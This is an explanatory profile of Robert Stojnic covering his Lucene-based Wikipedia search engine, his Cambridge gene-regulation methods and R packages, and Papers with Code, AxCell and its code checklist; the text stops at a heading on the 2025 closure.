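# Robert Stojnic: Wikipedia search, computational biology, Papers with Code and Meta AI

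## Who is Robert Stojnic, and what did he build for Wikipedia?

Robert Stojnic (also spelled Stojnić) is a software developer and computational biologist who wrote most of the search engine that Wikipedia used until 2014. The engine was open source, so anyone could read, use and change its code. His known work for Wikipedia dates mostly from the later 2000s, though he was still helping outside users of the software in 2010. He holds a doctorate in computational biology from the University of Cambridge and was chief technology officer at two technology companies, according to the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. In 2018 he and Ross Taylor founded Atlas ML, the London company that ran Papers with Code, a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their code, datasets and benchmark results (scores on fixed tests used to compare models). Meta, then called Facebook, bought the company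 in 2019. At Meta he co-authored Galactica (2022) and Llama 2 (2023), both large language models, which are neural networks that generate text after learning from a large body of text to predict what comes next.

### Wikipedia's search before Stojnic

A search engine normally answers a query by looking up its words in an index. Much like the index at the back of a book, it lists the articles that contain each word. For a two-word query, the engine fetches two lists and keeps the articles that appear on both. Without an index, it would have to scan every article for every search.

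Wikipedia at first used MySQL, the general-purpose database that stored its articles, for search. MySQL can index words, but text search is not its main purpose, and it could not keep up with Wikipedia's traffic. The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported in *Internal search function returns to service* that search had been mostly unavailable for many months and often failed at peak hours even when it was running. Readers got a Google or Yahoo search box instead.

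A developer known as Kate produced the first Lucene-based replacement in December 2004. Apache Lucene is an open-source Java library that programmers can use to build their own search engines. Wikipedia's developers soon took Kate's program down because it needed Sun's Java virtual machine, which was not free software. A version rewritten for GCJ, a free alternative, went into service in April 2005. By Kate's account in The Signpost, Lucene was handling a search load from the English Wikipedia that MySQL could not have handled even on the best hardware. The program already suggested spelling corrections and scored results for relevance, so neither idea began with Stojnic. A memory leak took it offline within days, and its three servers still hung from time to time and needed restarting in November 2005, according to The Signpost's *Search function modified* (2005).

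It is hard to say when Stojnic's own engine, lucene-search-2, took over. In a January 2014 blog post, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia and its sister sites, dated its home-grown Lucene system to "2005 or 2006" and named Stojnic as its main author. Price (2014) quotes the post at length in *Wikipedia Moving to New Search Technology, Elasticsearch*. Kate's program was also running in 2005, so the dates may cover both programs. The 2 in lucene-search-2 presumably marks Stojnic's engine as a successor.

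### How lucene-search-2 ranked articles

Stojnic, writing as Rainman on mediawiki.org, described version 2.1 in *search internals* as about 40,000 lines of Java around Lucene's low-level functions. Lucene handled the index and lookups. Stojnic's code added, among other things, a way to rank articles by sorting matches into three classes.

Every result had to be a "matched article", meaning it matched the terms of the query. This class contributed very little to the score and settled the order only where nothing else did. It used a somewhat customised version of Lucene's standard formula, which, roughly, rewards articles that use a query word often and gives rare words more weight.

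An "exact article" was one whose title roughly matched the query. The engine gave the highest score to a query identical to the title, then to one identical to a redirect, an alternative title that forwards the reader to the article. Queries scored lower if they changed the order of the title's words or left out stop words such as "of", so that "france history" found "History of France". Matches based on singular forms, synonyms, or titles that differed only in accents or punctuation scored lower still. For synonyms, Stojnic used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. He kept only words and phrases that belong to a single group, since these can replace each other in any context, and ended up with about 17,000 groups. He acknowledged that the engine could not turn "population of africa" into "african population".

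Titles were not the whole story even in this class, because the engine also weighed each article's rank:

rank = log(links to the article + links to its redirects)

A logarithm flattens large differences. In base 10, an article with 1,000 incoming links has a rank of 3 and one with 100,000 has a rank of 5. Still, an article with a very high rank could overtake one whose title fitted the query better. Rainman acknowledged that articles on general subjects tend to get more links in an encyclopedia, so years and countries rank very high. The article on a year may list people who died that year, but it is rarely the best result for a search on any of them.

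For a "relevant article" the engine multiplied two scores:

relevance = position of the query words in the article × relevance from links and titles

The position score was highest when the words appeared in exact order at the very beginning of the article. It was progressively lower for words at the beginning but out of order, in the first 500 words or before the first heading, in section headings, in order elsewhere in the text, and merely close together. Infoboxes, the panels of facts beside many articles, did not count as the beginning. The scheme relies on writers putting the main points first, which Stojnic thought they did in encyclopedias but not necessarily in other collections.

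The other factor used link analysis. The engine treated two articles as related if a third article linked to both, and as more strongly related if many articles did so or if the links were close together. For each article, the index stored the most closely related articles among those that linked to it. A search for "the hitchhikers guide to the galaxy" therefore also raised the score of the article on Douglas Adams, the book's author. Because the engine multiplied the two factors, a high score on one could not make up for a score near zero on the other.

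The search engine then typically halved the scores of talk pages and subpages, and on some sites, including Wikinews, it boosted recently edited pages.

Stojnic built all of this by hand, ordering the rules according to his sense of how an encyclopedia works. His description includes no measurement of how often readers found what they wanted. The Wikimedia Foundation seems to have still lacked a good measurement in December 2012, when its job advertisement *Software Engineer (Search)* (2012) listed building "precision/recall" benchmarks among the tasks. Precision is the share of results that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant articles that the search finds.

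### From "grabage" to "garbage"

The spell-checker rested on edit distance, the number of small changes that turn one word into another. Stojnic altered the usual count to fit the way people mistype. Swapping two neighbouring letters cost 1, where the standard measure charges 2. Repeating a letter cost nothing, and a wrong or missing first letter cost 2, since people seldom get the first letter wrong. Any other addition, deletion or change cost 1. By the rules that Rainman sets out, the query "grabage" would go through the system like this:

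1. The engine first compares a query with whole article titles, but only if it has more than seven letters. "Grabage" has exactly seven, so the engine skips this check.
2. It breaks the word into single letters, pairs and triples, and looks for indexed words that share them. "Garbage" has all the same letters, three of the same six pairs (ba, ag, ge) and two of the same five triples (bag, age). That should easily put it among the few hundred candidates that the engine examines.
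3. It works out the edit distance to each candidate. Swapping the "r" and the first "a" gives "garbage", at a distance of 1.
4. It compares metaphones, codes for how words sound, and throws out any candidate that sounds completely different. The two words have the same consonants in the same order, so "garbage" stays in.
5. It picks the candidate at the smallest distance and, among equals, the one that occurs most often in Wikipedia's text.

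The engine then suggests "garbage". If the reader accepts, the engine ranks results for the corrected word as it would for any other query, and an article or redirect with that title would score as an exact match.

Longer queries needed further checks, because two correctly spelled words can form a mistake together, as in "noble prize". The engine generated similar words for each term and checked which combinations occurred as phrases in Wikipedia. This worked well when one form was about 100 times more frequent than a similar one. For words that do not form a phrase, the engine used context from the other words in titles where a term appears, along with redirects, section headings and early links from those articles. It left "dasain", the name of a festival in Nepal, unchanged when the word appeared alone, but for "dasain heidegger" it suggested "dasein", the philosopher Martin Heidegger's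 term for existence. Stojnic admitted that the word index was very slow and that short words were difficult to check efficiently, because so many other words differ from them by only one or two changes.

### Servers, new features and outside users

Stojnic explains little about how the servers divided the work, beyond the phrase "scalable architecture". A ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's bug tracker, gives some details of a test installation. Its host names suggest that separate machines built the index and answered searches. A shared configuration file listed the wikis, and the index of titles was split into numbered parts, which an operator could place on different machines. Installation notes from a fan wiki about the Elder Scrolls games, UESP's *Lucene Search*, describe how edits could reach the index in what looks like the same software. An add-on to MediaWiki, the program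 that runs Wikipedia, supplied page data, and an update script took about a minute to run.

The system grew, and by December 2012 the Wikimedia Foundation was running search on 50 machines in two data centres, handling about 1,400 requests a second for more than 800 wikis.

Stojnic announced his best-documented improvements to Wikipedia's search engine on wikitech-l, the developers' mailing list, and Wikimedia added them to the English Wikipedia in October 2008. The Signpost's *MediaWiki search engine improved* (2008) calls them an important step after criticism that Wikipedia lacked standard search features. They included fuzzy search, which finds words spelled similarly to the query, and prefix search, which finds pages whose titles begin with given letters. At first, users had to type special commands to use some of these features. In an April 2009 comment on the article, the editor Teratornis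 complained that the prefix command cluttered the search field and still found a Google search box easier to use.

Stojnic also helped plan the search suggestions that appear as a reader types. In *Suggestion searching*, a feature request by the user nickpj, he proposed adapting a program by Julien Lemoine that used a prefix tree. Each branch of the tree adds a letter, so "Te" leads to every title that starts with those letters. Stojnic wanted to build the tree from the search index because rebuilding it from copies of the database had proved unreliable. He later dropped the tree and reimplemented Lemoine's idea inside the Lucene index.

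Other projects could use the engine too. SourceForge's *lucene-search* offers the server program under the GNU General Public License, a common open-source licence. The Linux project openSUSE tried the engine on its own wikis and had trouble with spelling suggestions until one of its members wrote to Stojnic. After the fix, the member told the openSUSE mailing list that the engine was "definitely a better option" than Sphinx, a rival search engine. The project switched its new wikis over in September 2010. In its announcement, openSUSE (2010) thanked Stojnic for "such a fantastic search engine" and for his personal help. These wikis were tiny next to Wikipedia (indexing took under a minute on the test server), so this is better evidence that outsiders could install the software than that it could handle a heavy load.

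### Why Wikimedia replaced it

Wikimedia announced on January 6, 2014 that it would move to Elasticsearch, another open-source search engine built on Lucene. The post that Price quotes also uses the word "fantastic" in praising the old system, and says it had scaled very well for about eight years. But serious operational problems had appeared in early 2013, Wikimedia's engineers could patch only some of them, and "Robert is no longer around". Wikimedia also no longer wanted to maintain a special-purpose engine when it could use either of two good general ones, Elasticsearch and Solr.

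The problems had started earlier than the post suggests. In December 2012 the Wikimedia Foundation advertised for someone to redesign search, and described the code as "in dire straits" and "plagued by bitrot", the decay of software that nobody keeps up to date. It also wanted an indexer that worked in nearly real time.

Solr and Elasticsearch both used Lucene, so Wikimedia was not replacing its search because of that library. The Next Web's *Wikimedia will replace its search with Elasticsearch for beta users in February* (2014) reports that Wikimedia chose Elasticsearch for its clear documentation, flexible query language and ability to rebalance an index across machines automatically. Wikimedia could also manage the indexes directly from MediaWiki. A developer of the replacement wrote in *Very open Elasticsearch installation* that building and deploying it had taken about six months.

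Wikimedia planned to make the new engine its main search in March or April 2014. The exact date of the final switch is unclear, but Wikimedia engineers Everett and Horohoe (2015) described the change as done by March 2015 in *Navigating Through the World's Encyclopedia*. They counted 870 million full-text searches and 3.1 billion prefix searches in December 2014, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Stojnic's engine had probably carried a similar load, since the old machines handled 1,400 requests a second two years before, although that figure may be a peak and may count requests differently. The clearer gain was that direct edits now usually reached the index in less than a minute.

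### Was he an "early core developer"?

Entrepreneur First describes Stojnic as "one of the early core developers at Wikipedia". "Core" fairly describes his work on the software, since he was the main author of a component that every Wikimedia site relied on, but it would be misleading if taken to mean a staff job. Wikimedia called him a volunteer in 2014. The Next Web did too, but it was reporting Wikimedia's announcement, so it isn't independent evidence. A comment of his own is consistent with volunteer status. When he offered to set up a test of search suggestions on Wikimedia's servers, he said he would need "some help from the root-access people", those with full control of the machines. Neither Wikimedia nor The Next Web mentions a paid role, though that doesn't rule out a period of contract work.

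"Early" is harder to justify. Wikipedia opened in 2001, and Kate and Brion Vibber, later its chief technical officer, had Lucene search running by April 2005. Stojnic may have joined soon afterwards, if Wikimedia's "2005 or 2006" refers to his code. The first firm date for his work is October 2008, and the last is 2010, when he helped openSUSE. He had left by January 2014, and the state of the code in 2012 suggests he had stopped maintaining it well before then.

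According to the biography, he also "scaled the community to billions of users". In 2012 the Wikimedia Foundation reported a monthly audience of 482 million people across all its projects and a volunteer community of just over 100,000.

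## What did he research at Cambridge?

The same biography is the only direct evidence for Stojnic's Cambridge doctorate in computational biology. His publications are consistent with it but don't prove it. The first address on his main paper, from November 2012, is the Cambridge Systems Biology Centre, and he gives nearly the same address in a guide to his software. Neither the biography nor his papers give the title, year or supervisor of his thesis, or mention an earlier degree. Boris Adryan may have been his supervisor, since he is listed last on the 2012 paper, where biologists usually put the head of the research group, but that is a guess.

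### Which protein matters?

Stojnic worked on gene regulation, how cells turn genes on and off. Proteins called transcription factors do much of this by attaching to particular regions of DNA and raising or lowering the activity of genes. Biologists can measure where a factor attaches across the whole genome and which regions are active in which tissue. But a factor often found at active regions is not necessarily switching them on.

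Stojnic, Fu and Adryan (2012) explain in *A Graphical Modelling Approach to the Dissection of Highly Correlated Transcription Factor* that transcription factors tend to bind in the same places. Some of them work together, but others may simply attach wherever the DNA is loosely packed and easy to reach. A factor that does nothing can therefore look almost as important as one that has an effect.

In an invented example with 100 regions, factor A attaches to 50, and 80% of those are active, compared with 20% of the other 50. Factor B has no effect, but it attaches to 40 of A's regions and 10 others.

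| | B attached | B not attached |
|---|---|---|
| A attached | 32 of 40 active (80%) | 8 of 10 active (80%) |
| A not attached | 2 of 10 active (20%) | 8 of 40 active (20%) |
| All regions | 34 of 50 active (68%) | 16 of 50 active (32%) |

Whether or not B is present, 80% of regions with A are active, compared with 20% of regions without A. Activity is therefore conditionally independent of B given A, even though regions with B are more than twice as likely to be active overall (bottom row).

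The paper calls A's link with activity "direct" and B's "indirect". A link is direct if it remains no matter which other factors the analyst holds fixed, and indirect if holding even one set of them fixed makes it disappear. A direct link is not necessarily causal, because the method cannot show whether a factor activates a region or attaches to it as a result of the activity.

### How NCPC works

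The paper's algorithm, Neighbourhood Consistent PC (NCPC), builds on an older one called PC, after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts from a table with one row per region. Each factor has a column of ones and zeros for attached or not, and a last column gives the region's activity. The program then works like this:

1. It tests each factor on its own and makes a list of candidates, the factors that have some link with activity.
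2. It tests each candidate again while holding one other candidate fixed, as the rows of the table above do with A. If the link disappears for any choice of the other candidate, it drops the factor.
3. It repeats this with two candidates held fixed, then three, and so on until too few candidates remain.
4. It labels the survivors "direct".
5. It goes back over the tests and looks for pairs in which each factor lost its link only when the program held the other one fixed. It labels these "joint".
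6. It labels the other dropped candidates "indirect". Factors that never made the list have no dependence.

Step 5 makes up for a weakness in PC. In another invented example, A and B both matter but nearly always attach together. Both attach to 45 regions, A alone to 3, B alone to 3 and neither to 49. To test A with B held fixed, the program has to compare 45 regions with 3, and 3 with 49. Groups of three are usually too small to show a difference, so the test finds no link and PC drops A. It drops B for the same reason, even though each factor had a clear link with activity at the start.

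NCPC keeps both. Stojnic and his co-authors proved that the joint pattern is mathematically inconsistent, so it cannot accurately describe how the factors and activity relate. They kept it anyway because it appears in small samples when factors overlap heavily. "Joint" is probably best read as "at least one of these matters, but there is too little data to say which".

The paper also describes an extended version of NCPC, called NCPC*, which looks for factors whose link appears only when the program holds others fixed. With unlimited data, perfect tests and no unmeasured factors, NCPC* would label everything correctly. Plain NCPC has no such guarantee, but it did better in most of the paper's simulations.

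### Tests on simulated data

A method like this is hard to check on real cells because nobody has a full list of the factors that control each region. Stojnic and colleagues therefore tested it on simulated data for which they knew the answer. They simulated 15 factors that overlapped about as much as real ones in fruit flies, and chose two of them to control activity. The paper's settings made the signal weak, with a region active about 21% of the time when both factors were attached, 5% with one and 2% with neither.

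A third factor was a decoy. In one scenario, the decoy and the two true causes represented a single factor measured at three successive times. In the other, all three shared a hidden cause.

The researchers generated 1,000 datasets for each combination of sample size (300, 500 or 1,000 regions) and correlation between the two true causes (0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75). They counted an answer as correct only if it named both causes and nothing else.

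Allowing for chance variation, NCPC with joint pairs included had a higher rate of correct answers than PC and seven other existing methods in every setting except the largest sample with zero correlation. That exception makes sense, because with plenty of data and no overlap there is little for step 5 to recover. With joint pairs included, NCPC missed far fewer true causes but reported slightly more false ones.

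These tests were designed to resemble the fly data to be analysed, and always had exactly two causes working together. The results are good evidence about problems of that kind, but weaker evidence about others.

Oddly, at a correlation of 0.75, NCPC did worse with 500 regions than with 300. The authors suspected the significance threshold, which sets how readily a test accepts a link that might be due to chance. They had used 0.05, and a stricter 0.01 gave better results. They advised users to look at the key tests and try another threshold if any result was close to the current one.

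### Twist and the fruit fly

For real data, Stojnic and his co-authors used measurements that Zinzen and colleagues published in 2009. These covered 310 regions of fruit-fly DNA and five factors involved in the mesoderm, the embryonic layer that gives rise to muscle. Zinzen's team measured each factor at some or all of five stages, producing 15 binding profiles. The average correlation was 0.46, high enough to cause problems for the older methods.

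Much of what NCPC found was already known, which is reassuring for a new method. For regions active only in the early mesoderm, it picked out the factor Twist at 2–4 hours into development. For regions active in visceral muscle, the muscle around the gut, it picked out Biniou, a factor found only in that tissue.

The new finding concerned regions active in both visceral muscle and somatic (body) muscle from about 8 hours. Two later factors, Mef2 and Biniou, attached to many of them, as expected. But NCPC also found a direct negative link with Twist at 2–4 hours. These regions were active later if Twist had *not* attached to them early. The authors suggested that the embryo may keep these regions shut at first, perhaps by packing the DNA too tightly for Twist to reach, and open them later for Mef2 and Biniou. They did not test this experimentally, and acknowledged it was unclear how a factor's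 absence could lead to activity several hours later.

The fly results also show how much the threshold can matter. Bagpipe is crucial for visceral muscle, but NCPC labelled it "indirect" because its test gave 0.06, just above the threshold of 0.05. Running many tests also produces some false links by chance. When the authors applied a standard correction for this, somatic muscle had no direct factors left, even though they allowed up to 30% of the findings to be false. Earlier experiments had found a weak but real signal there, so the authors considered the correction too strict and reported the uncorrected results.

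NCPC is also limited by two assumptions that often don't hold in living cells. The first is that the data include every factor directly linked to activity. If an important one is missing, a factor with no direct link that tends to attach in the same places can appear in the results instead. The second is that there are no feedback loops, in which a gene's activity affects the factors that control it. The authors thought that measurements at successive times could get around this problem, since each stage then depends only on earlier ones.

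Other Cambridge researchers later used related methods on a larger scale. *A graphical model approach visualizes regulatory relationships between genome-wide transcription factor binding* (Ng, Ruau and colleagues, 2016) combined four algorithms to separate direct from indirect links in 367 datasets from mouse blood cells.

### ddgraph and PWMEnrich

Stojnic and his co-authors released NCPC as ddgraph, a package for the statistical programming language R, and distributed it through Bioconductor, a free collection of R software for biologists. The package also runs the rival methods from the simulations, so users can compare the methods on their own data. It draws the results as a diagram with direct factors in ovals and indirect ones in rectangles. A line ending in a dot runs to each indirect factor from the one that explains it away. Unlike the usual diagrams of cause and effect, these diagrams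 can also show joint pairs.

His other R package, PWMEnrich, works from the DNA sequence itself. Each transcription factor tends to bind to a short pattern of DNA's four letters (A, C, G and T), called a motif. Biologists describe a motif with a position weight matrix (the PWM in the name), which has a score for each letter at each position. One example in the package comes from 42 stretches of DNA, each 11 letters long. All 42 have AGATAC in the middle, but the letters on either side vary.

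A common way to search for a motif is to slide the matrix along the DNA and count the places that score above a cutoff, but the count depends on the cutoff. Stojnić (2017), in *Overview of the PWMEnrich package*, describes a method that doesn't use a cutoff. The program averages the score over the whole sequence and compares it with the average for stretches of the same length from elsewhere in the genome. For flies, these come from 10,031 promoters, the stretches of DNA where cells begin reading genes. The result is a P-value, the chance that ordinary DNA would score at least as high. Stojnić reports that this method does as well as the best cutoff or better, but he cites as evidence his own paper with Adryan, which was still "in preparation".

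His first worked example is a well-studied region that helps control the fly gene *even skipped*. Biologists had already found sites there for five factors. PWMEnrich tested 852 motifs and recovered three of the five: Bicoid, Giant and Krüppel. It missed the two with the fewest known sites.

About 43 of the 852 motifs should pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance, and 37 did, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Bicoid came second on the list, which is good evidence, but Krüppel's best motif was only 31st.

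The program does better with several regions at once. Stojnić gave it 20 regions from a 2013 paper he had co-written with Hong Jin and others. In experiments, the factor Tinman had attached to these regions. The program ranked a Tinman motif second, just behind a very similar motif for another factor, which also shows that it cannot easily tell apart factors that prefer nearly the same letters.

Bioconductor was still distributing PWMEnrich in November 2025, as version 4.47.0. Its manual, *Package ‘PWMEnrich’* (Stojnic and Diez, 2025), lists Stojnic and Diego Diez as authors and Diez as the only maintainer.

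### Papers on Notch

Stojnic also co-authored at least four papers between 2015 and 2018 with the group of Sarah Bray, a Cambridge biologist who studies Notch. Notch is a receptor that lets neighbouring cells influence each other's development. When a signal activates it, part of the receptor breaks off and moves into the nucleus, where it works with a DNA-binding protein called CSL to switch on genes. The earliest paper, by Lenka Skalska, Stojnic and others, was about how the packaging of DNA changes when Notch is activated.

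In *Genes implicated in stem cell identity and temporal programme are directly targeted* (2016), Zacharioudaki, Housden and colleagues studied brain tumours that overactive Notch causes in fly larvae. They found 246 genes that Notch probably controls directly, because the genes were more active in the tumours and close to a place where CSL attached. They used PWMEnrich to search the DNA around CSL for motifs.

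In *Role of co-repressor genomic landscapes in shaping the Notch response* (2017), Chan, Cerda-Moya and colleagues mapped where on the genome Hairless is found. This protein is thought to keep Notch's target genes switched off until a signal arrives. They could not detect it at the control regions of *cut* and *wingless*, two of the best-known targets in the developing wing. Removing Hairless did not switch those genes on in most of the wing, so it cannot be the only thing keeping them off.

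Stojnic's own contribution is easiest to see in the last of the four, by Gomez-Lamarca, Falo-Sanjuan and colleagues (2018), in *Activation of the Notch Signaling Pathway In Vivo Elicits Changes in CSL*. They made CSL fluorescent, bleached a spot in the nucleus with a laser and timed how quickly glowing molecules moved back in. Molecules that spend longer attached to DNA return more slowly. To turn the timings into estimates, the team simulated molecules that drift freely, attach to DNA and let go again:

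change in attached molecules = attachment rate × free molecules − release rate × attached molecules

The program tried many combinations of values and kept those that came within 1% of the best match to the measurements. Its code is on Stojnic's GitHub account, which suggests that he wrote it.

Gomez-Lamarca and colleagues estimated that CSL stays on the DNA for only 0.5 to 2 seconds when Notch is inactive, and for about 10–15 seconds at its main group of target genes when Notch is active. The standard view had been that CSL stays on the DNA while its partners come and go. The paper came out in March 2018, the year Stojnic co-founded Atlas ML, but the date doesn't show when he left Cambridge, because research often appears long after the work is done.

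## How did Papers with Code begin, and what became of it?

There is little record of Stojnic's move from gene regulation to machine learning. Entrepreneur First says he led teams building machine-learning software as chief technology officer of two "deep tech" companies, but it doesn't name the companies or give dates. These jobs may have overlapped with his research at Cambridge.

Stojnic met Ross Taylor at a start-up incubator in 2018, according to AI Engineer's *Ross Taylor*, a conference biography. The incubator was probably Entrepreneur First, which lists Atlas ML among its companies, with Stojnic as chief executive and Taylor as chief technology officer. Taylor had a master's degree in economics from Cambridge and had worked on machine learning in sports betting and finance. He had also written PyFlux, an open-source Python library for modelling data recorded over time.

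They launched Papers with Code in July 2018, according to *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), a history by Codesota, a website intended to take over the original's role. Atlas ML had a second product, sotabench. Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, associated the company with automated testing and benchmarking of source code, which was presumably what sotabench did.

### From a paper to a results table

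In 2018, someone who wanted to try a published method often had to guess at search terms on GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, without knowing whether the authors had released any. Papers with Code put links to code next to the papers. It also collected the results, so readers could see which method scored best on a given test.

EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks from 2019, shows how the pieces fit together. The paper is on arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post their work. A user of Papers with Code could match it to a GitHub repository (a project's folder of code), either the authors' own or someone else's version. An annotator could then record a result in four parts:

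- task: image classification
- dataset: ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs
- metric: top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first guess is right
- score: 0.844, for the largest version, EfficientNet-B7

The first three parts define a leaderboard, and the score determines the model's place on it. The same model's top-5 accuracy (how often the right answer is among its first five guesses) was 0.971, which went on a separate leaderboard because it is a different metric.

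*Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (Tian, 2019) reported that when the site added leaderboards in February 2019, most of the data came from its own annotators, who had sorted more than 1,600 arXiv abstracts by hand. The team had also taken data from other open projects. The site then had over 500 leaderboards, 950 tasks and 8,500 papers with code. Anyone could edit it, and it kept earlier versions of each page, much like Wikipedia, where Stojnic had volunteered. In a Reddit post that Tian quotes, Stojnic invited readers to help with the annotation and said the new tables had already led the team to "research gems" it had not known about.

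All the data had a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone copy and adapt the material, even commercially, if they give credit and share their version on the same terms. Papers with Code (2019) kept a data repository on GitHub that linked to complete copies of the abstracts, code links, results tables, methods and datasets. The site regenerated these copies daily, and they became important in 2025.

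### Facebook buys the company

Facebook bought Atlas ML, whose legal name was Deeptide Ltd, in December 2019. The International Business Times thought the media would have missed the deal if Stojnic had not written a blog post about it. Neither side disclosed the price. The $40 million figure in the newspaper's report is a guess based on an estimate of what Facebook had paid for Scape Technologies, another British start-up. TechCrunch's sources thought the two prices might be close.

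Stojnic wrote that joining Facebook AI would speed up the site's growth. He praised the company for publishing code and models alongside its research, and promised that Papers with Code would stay neutral, open and free, and would go on "supporting all frameworks and research areas". The promise about frameworks was worth spelling out because Facebook was the main developer of PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks that competed with Google's TensorFlow.

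In Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020), published a few months later, Facebook similarly described Papers with Code as a free resource that depends on its community. Info-Tech Research Group, an outsider, speculated that Facebook had more self-interested motives, such as testing its own code faster and gaining access to a pool of possible recruits.

The site kept growing under its new owner. In October 2020 arXiv added a "Code" tab to its paper pages that linked to each paper's code. The site had 9,327 leaderboards by Codesota's count when it closed, up from about 500 in early 2019.

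### Reading results by machine

More than 33,000 machine-learning papers appeared on arXiv in 2019, and the number had been growing by around 50% a year, too fast for annotators to keep up by hand. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) described a program to help them. Taylor and Stojnic wrote the paper with five others.

AxCell reads a paper's LaTeX source, the text file from which authors typeset their papers. In a PDF it is often unclear where one cell of a table ends and the next begins, but the source marks this explicitly. The program goes through these stages:

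1. It sorts the tables into three kinds: main results, "ablations" (which compare variants of the authors' own method) and irrelevant ones. It drops the irrelevant ones.
2. It labels each remaining cell that is not a number as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, somebody else's model or "other". To help with this, it looks up the cell's content elsewhere in the paper. It hides the name itself from the classifier, which therefore has to learn from the surrounding words and cannot simply memorise famous models.
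3. For each number, it gathers clues from the labelled cells in the same row and column, the caption, passages that mention the table, the abstract and the full text.
4. It uses the clues to work out which leaderboard the number belongs to.
5. It discards other people's models and doubtful matches, and keeps only the paper's best result for each leaderboard.

Stage 4 uses a simple form of Bayes' rule, which treats each clue as independent of the others:

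P(leaderboard | clues) ∝ P(leaderboard) × P(clue 1 | leaderboard) × P(clue 2 | leaderboard) × …

A leaderboard therefore gets a high probability if it was likely to begin with and the clues are the kind one would expect for it. For example, "SST-2" in a caption points to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a dataset of film reviews. A word that could refer to ten datasets supports each of them only a tenth as strongly as a word that could refer to just one, before the program adjusts for words that turn up by accident. The program estimates how often this happens separately for each place in the paper.

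Kardas and colleagues first compared AxCell with TDMS-IE, an earlier program that read PDFs, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. AxCell scored 25.8 for complete and correct results, compared with 7.5 for TDMS-IE. The difference was much smaller, 61.9 to 59.2, when the programs only had to name the right leaderboard and not extract the reported result. So AxCell's advantage was mostly in picking the right number out of the table, where the LaTeX source should help.

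A second test used 2,802 results that annotators had already entered on Papers with Code. AxCell found about 23% of them, and only 37% of the results it extracted were completely right, for an overall F1 score of 28.7. That is far too low for a program to fill in the leaderboards unsupervised. The team used AxCell to help annotators instead. When an annotator pointed to a number in a table, AxCell suggested five leaderboards.

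This was much easier. In a test on tables that people had already labelled, the right leaderboard was among the five for 76% of results in speech recognition and 93% in semantic segmentation (labelling every part of an image). Word lists that the authors wrote by hand for those two fields raised the figures to 85% and 97%, but other fields might not do as well.

### Are the scores comparable?

The main objection to ranking papers by score is that two results on the same leaderboard may not be comparable, because one team may have trained its model on extra data or tested it under easier conditions. Papers with Code defined each leaderboard only by task, dataset and metric, which don't record such differences.

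This is hard to fix. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which presents newer tables for models that learn from networks of linked items, checks for outliers and excludes some results by hand. It acknowledges that incompatible results may still be grouped together, and that even people find it difficult to tell which results are compatible. Codesota complains that the tables on Papers with Code were unreliable toward the end, though it is promoting its own tables as a replacement.

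But without shared tables, authors can choose weak baselines (the older methods used for comparison), and readers may not notice. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* found that in 57.3% of papers reporting results on a dataset called Cornell, the best known result for a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, was better than every other kind of method in the paper. Kardas and colleagues mention a similar problem among ten language-modelling papers submitted to a 2018 conference, whose best baselines differed by more than 50 points on the usual measure. Leaderboards are good for exposing weak baselines, but much less trustworthy for deciding between two methods a fraction of a point apart.

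One partial remedy is for authors to publish the code that produced the score, since readers can then check how they ran the test.

### A checklist for research code

Papers with Code recommended exactly that in its ML Code Completeness Checklist of April 2020. Stojnic worked on the text himself: a copy of Papers with Code's *Resources for releasing research code in Machine Learning* (2020) records an edit of his from April 1. The list has five items, and Papers with Code's *Tips for Publishing Research Code* (2020) gives practical reasons for them:

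1. **Dependencies.** The authors should list the other software that their code needs, because people who cannot install it are likely to give up.
2. **Training code.** This should include the settings and any tricks behind the published results.
3. **Evaluation code.** Results often depend on small details that a paper has no room to explain.
4. **Pre-trained models.** Others can then check the results without the time and cost of training a model again.
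5. **A README file with results.** This introductory file should have a table of results and the exact commands that produce them.

The case for reproducibility here is more about saving other people's time than catching bad science. Someone who can run a method can also trust it, adapt it and build on it. In his 2019 announcement, Stojnic similarly treats open code and open access as ways to help a field move faster.

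The team also tried to show that following the list benefits authors. It hand-checked a random quarter of the official code repositories for papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, against the list. It compared the Python repositories by their GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Those with all five items had the most stars, with a median of 196 and a mean of 2,664.

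The mean is misleading because one of these repositories was PyTorch, which had 36,549 stars. Much of the field uses PyTorch, and a checklist had little to do with its popularity. There were also plenty of exceptions. A DeepMind project with three of the five items had 6,082 stars, while another repository with all five had 16.

The argument is also somewhat circular. The team based the checklist on what popular repositories had in common, so popular repositories were likely to score well on it. Well-known laboratories may also have both more fans and more time to tidy up their code. DevClass reported that the team admitted marketing and documentation could affect the number of stars, but the team still took a high checklist score as a sign of quality. The comparison shows that complete code and popularity go together, but not how many stars an author would gain by adding a README.

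NeurIPS adopted the checklist for code submissions in 2020. Papers with Code described it as recommended but not mandatory, and it was still voluntary in 2021, although Meta AI called it part of the official process. The conference already had a wider programme that included a policy on submitting code, a challenge in which people tried to reproduce papers, and an earlier checklist for the papers themselves (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020). Joelle Pineau, who had introduced that checklist, was a managing director at Facebook AI Research.

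About 75% of accepted papers at NeurIPS 2019 came with code, up from 50% the year before. Stojnic's checklist came later, so it cannot have caused the rise. *Position* (2026) later examined accepted papers at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share with public code fell at all of them in 2025. At CVPR and ICLR, the decline had begun in 2023, well before Papers with Code closed.

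Stojnic continued to teach reproducible research. The bibliography *Robert Stojnic* lists two tutorials from 2022: *Towards Reproducible Machine Learning Research in Natural Language Processing*, at the ACL conference, and *Towards Reproducible Machine Learning Research in Information Retrieval*, at SIGIR in Madrid. Information retrieval is the study of search, which he had worked on earlier for Wikipedia.

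### The 2025 closure

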